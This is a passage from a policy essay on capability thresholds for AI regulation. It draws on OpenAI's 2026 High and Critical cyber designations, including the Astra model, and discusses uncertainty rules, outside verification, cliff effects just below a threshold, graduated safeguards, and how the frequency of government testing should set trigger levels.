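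These lines affected what OpenAI did in 2026. According to its system card, GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on 5 February, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, which it did as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

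None of this required anyone to decide whether Astra was AGI. A line for cyberattacks is far more useful to a security team than a line for general intelligence, because cyberattacks are what the team worries about. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments base safety measures on specific capabilities that alter existing risks, base help for workers on observed changes in employment, and continue investing in innovation whatever anyone believes about when AGI will arrive.

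The example also shows that a trigger needs a rule about uncertainty. OpenAI acted in February because it thought the model might be High, and in August because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A company with the same written policy that waited for proof would have behaved quite differently.

It also matters who decides whether a system has met a definition. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system has met it, who can check the verdict and who may revise the wording. OpenAI wrote the definitions of High and Critical and applied them to its own model. Outside checks are still weak across the industry. Mother Jones reports that METR's access to companies depends on the companies' own policies, although Anthropic has promised six METR staff access much like an employee's.

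### What happens just below a line

The main drawback of a line is that nearly identical systems on either side of it get very different treatment. The European presumption applies to a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations but not to one trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴, though presumably nobody could tell the two apart by using them. Labels also hide changes between one line and the next. A model that has just become High has the same label as one that is almost Critical, and somebody who followed only the labels from February to August would have seen no change in OpenAI's models until the company said Astra might be Critical.

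If crossing a line is burdensome, companies also have a reason to stop just short of it, test less thoroughly, or argue that a borderline result falls below it. Many systems just below the line could then do more harm together than one system above it.

A rule can draw a line without making the consequences jump when someone crosses it. Someone who pays 20% tax on income above £12,000 owes 20 pence after earning a pound too much, whereas someone who loses a £2,000 grant by earning that extra pound is £1,999 worse off. Some safety measures could work like the tax. For example, the number of hours that outside experts spend testing a model could rise with its measured ability instead of going from none to hundreds at one point. Other measures cannot be gradual, because a company either releases a model's weights or does not.

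Sarma and colleagues suggest lines that prompt people to reconsider their plans before any automatic response. Governments would revise plans that assume AGI is distant if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A slightly misplaced line does less damage when crossing it leads only to a review.

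The less often a government tests AI models, the lower its trigger for action needs to be. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A government that tests once a year and wants to act before models can complete 160-hour tasks should therefore set its trigger at 20 hours, because a model that falls just short of 20 hours at one test could be followed by one that reaches about 160 hours by the next. If it tests every four months, it can set the trigger at 80 hours.
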